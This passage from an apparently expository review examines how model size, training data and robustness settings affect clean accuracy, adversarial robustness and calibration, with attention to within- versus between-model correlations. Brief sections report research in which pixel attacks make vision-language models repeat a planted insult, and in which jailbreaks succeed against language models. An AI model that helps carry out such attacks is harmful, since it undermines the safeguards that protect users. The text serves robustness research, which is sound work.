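Among networks of the same depth, the more accurate ones have a smaller Alpha, as the theory predicts, but this trend reverses in the combined data. An engineer who used the combined trend to choose the weight decay for a 13-layer network would probably choose badly, since the correlation of −0.74 means the network with the larger Alpha is less accurate in about 87% of pairs.

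The reversal is less clear for LogSpectralNorm, which has almost no relationship with accuracy among the 13-layer networks. The strength of the reversal is also hard to judge, because Martin and Mahoney tabulate correlations only within groups and show the combined trends as fitted lines. The other task, with 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, has no reversal. As accuracy rises, alpha falls and LogSpectralNorm rises, both within the groups and overall.

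Martin and Mahoney argue that the paradox arises because scale follows large changes in architecture, such as depth, while shape follows finer changes in training. Multiplying the two in each layer and averaging the products gives a third measure, AlphaHat. The reversal on SVHN disappears with AlphaHat, but the measure is not a general solution. In five of the six CIFAR-10 groups, its rank correlation with accuracy is between −0.06 and 0.10, and in the sixth it is 0.70, the opposite direction from SVHN. They suspect that many of the CIFAR-10 networks had trained for too long, since higher training accuracy often went with lower test accuracy.

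### Networks too small to be robust

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues varied network size and training together to study robustness. They began with a tiny network for handwritten digits, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer, and kept doubling it. They trained each size on unaltered images, on images altered by PGD, and on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one large step. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

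After PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, which is right about one time in ten, even though ordinary training could make a network of that size accurate. A network four doublings larger had a clean accuracy of 99.2% after ordinary training and 98.8% after PGD training. The PGD-trained version also classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest PGD attack.

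If a network is too small to draw the more complicated boundary that robustness requires, it can have the lowest loss under attack when its output ignores the image. A network that always assigns 10% probability to each of the ten digits has a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, and no attack can increase it. Adversarial training will favour this solution over any classifier whose loss under attack is higher.

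The results were less encouraging on CIFAR-10 photographs, where Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with one whose layers were ten times wider. The wider network had a lower loss under attack, but its clean accuracy was still 87.3% after PGD training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. A network large enough for digits may be too small for photographs, or photographs may contain a conflict between accuracy and robustness that no amount of capacity removes.

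Even without adversarial training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks a little better, especially when the perturbations were small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), however, concludes that capacity does not improve real robustness. In a network with four convolutional layers, adding filters improved resistance to gradient-based attacks but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves its own optimisation problem. The paper's conclusion is too broad if it includes adversarially trained networks, because size did help them in later experiments with much stronger attacks.

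### Twelve sizes with the same training

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran the most systematic of those experiments in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They adversarially trained Wide ResNets of four depths and three widths on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them with a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack. They trained each size once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from the internet. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, for the networks trained with the extra images. Widths are multiples of the basic design's width.

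| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 90.93, 58.41 | 91.71, 59.81 | 91.63, 59.90 |
| 34 | 91.45, 58.52 | 91.84, 59.61 | 92.14, 60.90 |
| 40 | 91.47, 59.47 | 91.66, 60.44 | 91.98, 60.97 |
| 46 | 91.71, 59.40 | 91.78, 60.56 | 92.08, 61.14 |

Larger networks tend to have higher clean and robust accuracy, and the correlation between the two across the 12 sizes is 0.86. For the networks trained only on CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.67, or 0.54 without the smallest network, whose clean accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. These correlations compare real models with the training setting held fixed, as reading down one column does for the nine invented models.

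Robust accuracy does not depend only on the number of parameters. A network with 46 layers and width 15 takes about as long to train as one with 28 layers and width 20, but its robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher after training on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with the extra images.

Gowal and colleagues varied the robustness settings only for the smallest network, but their results for it still let us compare changing the training with changing the size. All rows except the last include the extra images.

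| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, width 10, ε = 8/255 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Same network, ε = 9.6/255 | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| Same network, TRADES | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| Same network, TRADES with ε = 9.6/255 | 85.79% | 58.64% |
| 46 layers, width 20, ε = 8/255 | 92.08% | 61.14% |
| 28 layers, width 10, ε = 8/255, no extra images | 84.85% | 50.80% |

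Increasing $\varepsilon$ by a fifth lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. Switching to TRADES raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. Making both changes gave worse results on both measures than TRADES alone, so that version lies below the frontier. By contrast, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.7.

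The extra images mattered more than network size. Averaged over the 12 networks, they raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and robust accuracy by 7.9. But when Gowal and colleagues assembled their own sets, robust accuracy was slightly lower with a million extra images (58.89%) than with 500,000 (59.12%). They had ranked the images by resemblance to the CIFAR-10 classes, so the larger set contained poorer matches.

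### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived several scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and the study covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

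One of their laws predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the results. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images, and $E$ is larger when the images are poorer. The law predicted the loss well on datasets from two generators left out of the fit.

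Here $L$ is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the robustness weight at 5 throughout, so their grid shows how one point on the trade-off curve moves, but not the shape of the curve.

A fixed computing budget limits the product of network size $N$ and dataset size $D$, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. With poor images, the best use of ten times more computing power was to make the network about 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. Good images are more useful for training, so the best dataset increase was larger, at about 2.7 times, with a network 3.6 times larger.

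Many earlier networks were too large for their datasets. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%, with a clean accuracy of 93.11%. Larger networks trained with the same computing power did worse. Robustness could therefore fall with size when computing power is fixed, but would rise with size if each network were trained on as much data as it could use.

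With more computing power, their best network reached a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, gains of 0.6 and 2.1 points over the 79-million-parameter network. Progress on the benchmark has since been slow, and the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached only 75.28%.

Their laws predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the network and dataset. Reaching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that scaling up current methods would be impractical.

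To find out why robust accuracy might level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images, and from their answers the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Some had become ambiguous. In others, the attack had made a different object appear, and the network and most of the people named the same wrong class.

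If people correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 altered images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The agreement is suggestive, but the study tested very few people, they knew its purpose, and some of the images were hard to classify before the attack.

This finding complicates the argument of Yang and colleagues that image classes are too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another at this budget. Photographs of different classes in the dataset are far apart, but an attacker can apparently produce a convincing picture, not itself in the dataset, of another class. If the label really changes within the budget, neither more data nor a larger network can remove the conflict. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

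The same pattern probably extends to ImageNet. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger networks generally had higher robust accuracy there under AutoAttack.

### Language models by size

Preference training teaches a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that it made small models less capable, but not large ones. In that case, the larger models started out more capable and also avoided the loss of capability from training.

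That result may not hold for other kinds of training. Refusal training cut the average reasoning score of Huang's 32-billion-parameter model by almost half, perhaps because of what the training data left out. Making a model larger does little to prevent losses caused by such gaps in the data.

Research summarised by Zimmerli and colleagues finds that larger language models are consistently more accurate, but not consistently more robust to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues studied language models of different sizes, with and without adversarial training. They found that for a model of fixed size, an attacker gains more from extra computing power than a defender does. But the defender's gains increase with model size, so a large enough model might eventually give the defender the advantage.

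By contrast, Gowal's team found that robust accuracy rose fairly steadily with size, but they used adversarial training on all of their networks. A larger language model without adversarial training is more capable, but nothing in its training teaches it to use that capability to resist an attacker.

### Extra computation when answering

A developer can also vary resources without changing a model's weights, by giving the finished model more computing power each time it answers, for instance by letting it reason for longer. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found longer reasoning made OpenAI models more resistant to many text jailbreaks but helped much less against altered images. Image attacks on one model succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested.

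McDonald and colleagues suspected that extra computation helps only a model that already understands attacked inputs well enough to follow its instructions. They tested three related models that answer questions about images, and averaged each model's scores under attack on four standard tests. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, scored 1.0. FARE-LLaVA, which had an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, scored 20.1. Delta2-LLaVA, which had adversarial training both when its encoder learned from web images and when it learned to follow instructions, scored 61.5.

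In one experiment, the researchers placed a written insult in a photograph and asked the model to describe the image. An attacker then altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. Some prompts also told the model to ignore the text and describe only the rest of the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps of PGD. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the insult.

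| Model | Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning greatly helped the model with the most adversarial training but had no measurable effect on the model with less. The model with no adversarial training did no better with the warning, and perhaps worse, but each figure averages only two runs and that model's results varied widely.

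The warning itself adds very little computation. McDonald and colleagues also tested repeating an instruction many times in the prompt, a crude way to make the model spend more computation on it. This also added more robustness to models that were already robust. Less robust models benefited only when the researchers reduced the attacker's budget.

The three models differ in several aspects of their training, so comparing one model before and after training is more convincing. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After McDonald's team adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder, longer reasoning improved its robustness substantially.

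In the acquisition-allocation model, an individual that allocates nothing to a trait doesn't improve that trait by acquiring more resources. Similarly, more computing power seems to add robustness mainly when training has already made the model somewhat robust. It is therefore risky to use ordinary models to predict how much robustness a developer would gain by scaling up an adversarially trained one.

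### Whether larger models face a gentler trade-off

The frontier between two properties can move outward without changing its slope. A larger model is then better on both, but its developer still gives up as much of one for each point of the other as with a smaller model. Comparing slopes requires results from several robustness settings at each of at least two model sizes, which Gowal's and Bartoldson's teams did not report.

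In their TRADES experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10 with the same PGD attack. The results include a small grid that varies size and training together, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Network | Robustness weight 1 | Robustness weight 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.01%, 44.68% | 81.72%, 50.64% (weight 5) |
| WRN-34-10 | 88.64%, 49.14% | 84.92%, 56.61% (weight 6) |

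Both patterns appear in these four real networks. In each row, the more accurate network is less robust, while in each column the larger network is better on both measures. The correlation between accuracy and robustness across all four is about −0.39. If a laboratory released one network of each size, the larger network would be better on both measures in two of the four possible pairs, and the more accurate network would be less robust in the other two.

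At the same clean accuracy, the larger network is eight or nine points more robust than ResNet-18, but it loses at least as much clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising the weight gained the larger network 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with 1.1 for ResNet-18. However, the two networks cover different ranges of clean accuracy, and each further point lost along a TRADES curve gains less robustness. Over the larger network's range, from 88.64% to 84.92%, interpolating the ResNet-18 results gives a robust accuracy that rises from about 39.8% to 48.5%, or 2.3 points for each point lost.

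A comparison of two networks with different architectures cannot settle the question. Other results at a single setting are also mixed. Among the three ImageNet architectures that Salman and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones did not consistently lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training. The trade-off weakened most clearly in Mądry's tiny digit-recognition networks and Bai's small language models, which may have lacked the capacity to learn both objectives at once.

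There is fairly strong evidence that the frontier moves outward with size for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, provided that the data grow too. Evidence that the trade-off also becomes less steep is weak, except where the smaller model was too small for the task.

None of these studies reports calibration alongside accuracy and robustness over a full grid of sizes and settings. The loss in Bartoldson's scaling law is not a substitute for calibration error because, like the Brier score, it also falls when a network becomes more accurate. Filling the gap would take a lot of compute. Five sizes at five budgets already require 25 training runs, before any repeats to measure chance variation, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Measuring calibration on the finished networks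 would add very little compute, because the same test images can be used to measure both accuracy and confidence.

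## What each level of comparison can support

A hospital choosing between two classifiers may find that the one with higher clean accuracy also has higher robust accuracy, while an engineer adjusting one of them may find that raising its clean accuracy lowers its robust accuracy. A researcher with results for several model sizes, each trained at several settings, can estimate both relationships at once.

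### A regression with two slopes

Let $x_{ij}$ be the clean accuracy of a network of size $i$ at training setting $j$, let $y_{ij}$ be its robust accuracy, and let $\bar x_i$ be the average clean accuracy at that size. The regression splits clean accuracy into the size average and the distance from it, each with its own slope:

$$y_{ij}=a+\beta_B\,\bar x_i+\beta_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)+e_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_B$ is the slope between sizes, $\beta_W$ is the slope within a size, $a$ is a constant and $e_{ij}$ is the error. For the nine invented models, the fit is exact:

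$$y_{ij}=-57.33+1.33\,\bar x_i-1.00\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)$$

The large network at the high $\varepsilon$, for instance, has a clean accuracy of 84% and a size average of 88%, which gives $-57.33+117.33+4=64$.

Yair Mundlak published an equivalent regression in 1978. It uses $x_{ij}$ in place of the distance from the average, so the coefficient on $\bar x_i$ becomes $\beta_B-\beta_W$, which is 2.33 here. Testing whether that coefficient is zero tests whether the two slopes are equal.

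A regression that ignores size gives a slope of about 0.62. This is an average of the two slopes, weighted by the shares of the variation in clean accuracy that lie between and within sizes:

$$0.69\times 1.33+0.31\times(-1)\approx 0.62$$

The pooled slope of 0.62 mispredicts the effect of changing either $\varepsilon$ or model size. Raising $\varepsilon$ by one step lowers clean accuracy by four points, so the slope predicts that robust accuracy will fall by 2.5 points, but it rises by four. Increasing model size by one step raises clean accuracy by six points, so the slope predicts that robust accuracy will rise by 3.7 points, but it rises by eight.

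The same regression can be run on the four networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES, two sizes at two robustness weights each. The slope is +2.16 between sizes and −1.42 within them. The pooled slope is −0.64, negative because only 22% of the variation in clean accuracy lies between the two sizes. The slope between sizes comes from a line through two points, so it has no measurable margin of error.

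### Repeated measurements of 11 people

Psychologists have a related statistic for data in which each person contributes several measurements. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, fit a line for each person, with the same slope for everyone but a different height. The size of the correlation is

$$|r_{rm}|=\sqrt{\frac{SS_{\text{measure}}}{SS_{\text{measure}}+SS_{\text{error}}}}$$

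and its sign is that of the common slope. $SS_{\text{measure}}$ is the variation within people that the slope explains, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation within people that it leaves unexplained. If we treat each size as a person, the slope explains all the variation within sizes in the nine models, so the correlation is −1. It would still be −1 if every version of the large network gained ten points of robust accuracy, since each size has its own line.

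This correlation measures how consistent a trade-off is, but not how steep. One engineer could gain 0.1 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and another could gain 10, yet both could have a correlation of −1. To compare how steep their trade-offs are, they need the slope $\beta_W$.

One dataset that Bakdash and Marusich analyse comes from 11 people who each completed four blocks of 288 visual search trials. It contains each person's average response time and accuracy for each block.

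| Comparison | Correlation of response time with accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks by the same person | −0.41 | −0.66 to −0.07 |
| Averages of the 11 people | +0.59 | −0.01 to +0.88 |
| All 44 blocks pooled | +0.38 | +0.09 to +0.61 |

The correlation across the 11 people is not statistically significant ($p=0.06$), and such a small sample leaves it very uncertain. The pooled result looks more certain only because pooling treats the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 different people.

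The within-person correlation of −0.41 between response time and accuracy means that people were less accurate in their slower blocks, so speed and accuracy rose together within a person. Bakdash and Marusich reverse the sign when they interpret it as a speed-accuracy trade-off, in which a person who works faster makes more mistakes. The axis label in their plotting code, in *Reproduce Paper Results*, confirms that the variable is response time in seconds. Between people, the estimate suggests that slower people were more accurate. Both signs are the opposite of those in the speed-accuracy example from Kievit and colleagues, in which fast people are accurate but anyone who hurries makes mistakes.

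The data do not disprove the trade-off. The paper describes no instruction to hurry in some blocks and take care in others, so the differences between blocks may have come from practice, which could make a person both faster and more accurate, or from tiredness, which could make them slower and less accurate. Comparing checkpoints of a neural network has the same limitation. Repeated measurements of one person or network reveal a trade-off reliably only when the researcher deliberately changes the relevant setting.

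Correlations at the two levels can have the same sign. In a second dataset, 72 people had brain scans about five years apart. The correlation between age and the volume of the cerebellar hemispheres was −0.70 within people and about −0.4 between people.

### Why the right level depends on the causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that no statistical rule can determine whether to trust the combined data or the separate groups. According to Kievit and colleagues, he showed that dividing data into groups is sometimes right but can also create a misleading association, and that different causal structures can produce the same data.

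Suppose that 40 laboratories each train one network, and half of them use a new robustness method. The table gives their average robust accuracy.

| Training images | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 60% (15 networks) | 62% (5 networks) |
| Few | 50% (5 networks) | 52% (15 networks) |
| All networks | 57.5% | 54.5% |

The new method is two points better in each row but three points worse overall. If the laboratories collected their images before choosing a method, and those with many images happened to prefer the old one, then the right comparison is within rows, and adopting the new method would add two points.

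Alternatively, the new method may need so much computing power that most laboratories using it can train on only a few images. The method then causes the lack of images. If the laboratories are otherwise alike, a laboratory with a fixed computing budget should expect to lose three points by adopting the method. The table is the same in both cases, so deciding whether to adopt the method requires knowing what determined the number of images.

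Selection can also create a correlation. Suppose clean and robust accuracy are unrelated, but developers submit a network to a leaderboard only if it is outstanding on at least one of them. Every submitted network with mediocre clean accuracy must then have outstanding robust accuracy, so the two are negatively correlated among the entries.

### Size as a common cause

In the nine invented models, two equations generate all the scores. Let $s$ be 0, 1 or 2 for the small, medium and large networks, and let $u$ be −1, 0 or 1 for the low, middle and high $\varepsilon$:

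$$\text{clean}=76+6s-4u,\qquad \text{robust}=44+8s+4u$$

Clean and robust accuracy are correlated because they have common causes, and neither appears in the equation for the other. Each slope is one cause's effect on robust accuracy divided by its effect on clean accuracy, which gives $8/6\approx 1.33$ between sizes and $4/(-4)=-1$ within a size. If an engineer raised clean accuracy in some other way, perhaps by correcting mislabelled training images, the engineer couldn't use either slope to predict the change in robust accuracy.

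Published models have other possible common causes, such as release date. RobustBench's ImageNet entries published in 2024 averaged almost 15 points higher in clean accuracy than those from 2019. That is about twice the gap between the ten most robust ImageNet networks and the rest, so progress over time could account for the whole gap. Adding release date to the regression helps only if some old networks are large and some new ones are small, because otherwise the effects of date and size are nearly impossible to separate.

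Shared training recipes cause a similar problem. If one developer trains only large networks with a good recipe and another trains only small ones with a poor recipe, we cannot separate the effect of size from that of the recipe, however many networks they release. Ten such networks may also provide little more information than two, because each developer's networks resemble one another. It is better to estimate the slope between sizes separately for each developer and check whether it recurs across developers.

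Gowal and colleagues avoid both problems because they trained all 12 networks themselves with the same recipe. Size is therefore the most plausible reason that the networks' clean and robust accuracy rise together. But computing power also varies, because larger networks take longer to train on the same images.

### Two inferences across levels

When two properties correlate across models, people sometimes infer that raising one will raise the other. Gowal's results let us test this inference and the opposite one, that a more accurate model must be less robust because one model showed a trade-off.

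Across the 12 network sizes trained with extra images, robust accuracy rises by about 2.4 points for each additional point of clean accuracy. When the team increased $\varepsilon$ by a fifth in the smallest network, robust accuracy rose by about 0.23 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Using each rate to predict the other kind of change gives the following results, in percentage points.

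| Change to the smallest network | Change in clean accuracy | Predicted change in robust accuracy | Actual change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ε by a fifth | −1.54 | −3.7, from the slope between sizes | +0.36 |
| Enlarge to 46 layers and width 20 | +1.15 | −0.3, from the effect of ε | +2.73 |

Both predictions have the wrong sign. The 0.36-point gain is small enough that it might be due to chance, but even a true effect of zero would be far from the predicted 3.7-point loss.

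An inference across levels can also give the right answer. In Gowal's experiments, adding 500,000 images raised both clean and robust accuracy, as one would expect from the across-model correlation. The opposite inference, that a trade-off within one model applies to all others, is valid when the data impose a fixed limit and the models have already reached it, as can happen in the weak-features task.

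### Choosing between finished models

A buyer comparing finished models should test them on inputs like those expected in use and run the same attack on each. How much accuracy a developer gave up for robustness doesn't matter here, because the buyer can't choose the unreleased version. A trade-off within one model also doesn't imply that the more accurate of two candidates is less robust.

An across-model correlation can help estimate a missing score from one that has been measured. If the relationship is linear with correlation $r$, knowing one score multiplies the standard deviation of the error in guessing the other by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.86, like that across Gowal's 12 sizes, leaves 51% of the original standard deviation. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 20% between accuracy and RMS calibration error across chat models, which leaves roughly 98%, so a buyer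 who needs calibrated confidence has to measure calibration directly.

Estimating a missing score also requires that the candidates resemble the models in the study, and shortlisted models often do not. If a buyer has already excluded every model with low clean accuracy, the rest vary less in size and age, so training settings may account for more of their differences. The correlation could then be weak or negative, even if it is strongly positive across all published models.

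### Setting the training of one model

An engineer choosing $\varepsilon$ or a robustness weight needs an experiment that varies only that setting. Leaderboards and comparisons between models of different sizes don't measure its effect.

The engineer also has to decide how much clean and robust accuracy are each worth. Among the eight TRADES weights listed earlier for ResNet-18, a weight of 3 gives the highest sum of the two, 133.49, although a weight of 2 is almost as good at 133.44. For someone who values a point of robust accuracy only a third as much as a point of clean accuracy, a weight of 0.2 is best. That valuation may make more sense where attacks are rare but people use the classifier every day.

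This calculation assumes that the CIFAR-10 results also apply to the images the classifier will process in use, and that the test attack resembles a real one. It also assumes that each version is close to the frontier and was not, for example, trained for too long. The runs also need to be repeated, because a gap of 0.05 between two sums is much smaller than ordinary variation between runs.

### Forecasting a larger model

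The best basis for a forecast is a series of models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe and setting. A trade-off curve from one size cannot replace such a series.

Even a well-controlled series does not justify extrapolating in a straight line. In the invented example, each step up in size adds six points of clean accuracy, so two steps above the large network, clean accuracy would be 100% at the middle $\varepsilon$ and an impossible 104% at the low one. A scaling law with a limit on accuracy avoids this, but the limit is an estimate, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested sizes. The forecaster also has to assume that the developer will supply enough data for the larger network.

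A correlation across published models can help predict the robustness of next year's releases from their accuracy, provided that developers keep changing size, data and training together as they have in the past. It cannot predict what would happen if a developer changed only the size.

### Crediting a method with a safety gain

Suppose the invented laboratory replaces its small network at the low $\varepsilon$ with its large network at the high $\varepsilon$, then announces that stronger adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from 40% to 64% while also improving clean accuracy. Changing the size first and $\varepsilon$ second separates the effect of size from the effect of stronger training.

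| Step | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the network | +12 | +16 |
| Raise ε from low to high | −8 | +8 |
| Total | +4 | +24 |

The larger network produced two-thirds of the gain in robustness and hid the eight-point loss in clean accuracy caused by raising $\varepsilon$. To measure the training method's contribution, the laboratory needs to compare the same network trained with and without it.

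Ren and colleagues note that holding the model constant is a common norm in research on out-of-distribution detection, where a model has to recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on. But they argue that such norms have historically been weak. In early work on corrupted images, researchers proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later studies shifted towards metrics that correlate more strongly with it.

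Ren and colleagues also cite BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions give enough context to determine the answer, and its creators presented these as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with general ability, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has used these scores as a safety measure. The researchers expect strong pressure to break a norm whenever building a more capable model can raise a popular safety score.

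One remedy is to design benchmarks that control for ability. RMS calibration error does this by leaving out the refinement term that makes the Brier score track accuracy. This makes it harder for a developer to present an increase in model size as a safety gain, even if nobody enforces a norm against it.

The objection is persuasive about headline scores, but only a few examples support the claim that norms erode, and out-of-distribution detection is a counterexample. A benchmark that is uncorrelated with ability also cannot show which method produced a good score. If a new chatbot has a low RMS calibration error, only a controlled comparison can show whether the cause is temperature scaling, different training data or the method being promoted.

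Benchmark organisers could also enforce the norm by requiring developers to submit an untreated version with every model. That would spare later researchers from having to find one, as Bunzel had to.

Holding the architecture constant is still not enough if the method comes with extra data or computing power. Gowal's 500,000 additional images would make almost any change introduced with them look good. The model trained without the method also needs to be tuned just as carefully, as Rice and colleagues found when they revisited TRADES.

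### Deciding which research to fund

A funder wants to know which safety problems developers will leave unsolved as they build larger models. A trade-off within one model is not enough to determine this, because even if improving a property in one network makes another property worse, the first may still improve as models get larger.

Ren and colleagues advise researchers to focus on problems that scaling is unlikely to solve. They correlated benchmark scores with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute was known or estimated. The correlation is 86.1% for ANLI, a set of difficult reasoning questions, but between −9.2% and −22.5% for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. With only 21 models, none of the three negative correlations is clearly different from zero. Still, these results give a funder no reason to expect that more compute alone will stop jailbreaks.

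A high correlation is a weaker reason to end support for research on a property, because the property may improve with size only as a result of earlier safety research. Gowal's team, for example, used adversarial training on all of its networks. If developers stopped using it, the correlation across Gowal's network sizes would not predict the results.

The improvement may also be too slow, which a rank correlation does not show. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a blog post about the study, argued that what matters for safetywashing is how much a score rises with general ability. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves with scale, but so slowly, by Bartoldson's estimate, that research on better methods would still be valuable.

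Ren and colleagues also suggest judging a new safety technique by whether it makes safety improve with scale. Adversarial training partly meets this standard for image classifiers. Testing a technique this way requires models of several sizes both with and without it, because the test compares how safety changes with scale in the two groups.

Greater capability can also increase risk while improving some safety scores. The WMDP benchmark gives higher scores to models with less hazardous knowledge, and its correlations with general ability are between −81% and −88%. A funder therefore has to consider how people could misuse a more capable model as well as which of its faults will disappear.

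### What a study should report

A study helps readers most by publishing the full set of scores, with the model size, training setting and random seed for each run. Readers can then calculate the slopes within and between model sizes. For robustness, they also need the training budget, the test budget and the attack. For calibration, they need RMS or expected calibration error before and after temperature scaling, because a Brier score alone does not separate calibration from accuracy.

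Kievit and colleagues advise researchers to state the level at which a proposed mechanism operates, and to plot the data. A claim about what $\varepsilon$ does to a network concerns changes within one architecture, so the plot should connect the versions of each architecture with a line. Bakdash and Marusich recommend giving the repeated-measures correlation with its confidence interval and degrees of freedom, which are

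$$N(k-1)-1$$

for $N$ architectures at $k$ settings each. Two architectures at two settings have one degree of freedom, so even a correlation of −0.99 would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. Three at three settings have five, and a correlation beyond about −0.75 would pass. With five at five settings, about −0.43 is enough.

A single slope can hide differences between architectures. If half showed a steep trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy and the other half showed the two rising together, the common slope could be near zero. Moeller relays the psychologist Jens Asendorpf's proposal to report the percentage of individuals who follow the overall pattern. For AI models, this would be the percentage of architectures in which raising robustness lowered clean accuracy. Estimating how the slope varies requires more data, and Bakdash and Marusich give five groups as a typical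 minimum.

Studies of published models should also list each model's developer, family and release date, so that researchers can check whether a correlation persists within families and whether it depends on a single developer. Ren and colleagues ask creators of new safety benchmarks to report how scores correlate with general ability, and to reassess that correlation as developers adopt new training techniques. Adding results for at least one model before and after a safety intervention would let readers compare the across-model correlation with a within-model effect on the same benchmark.
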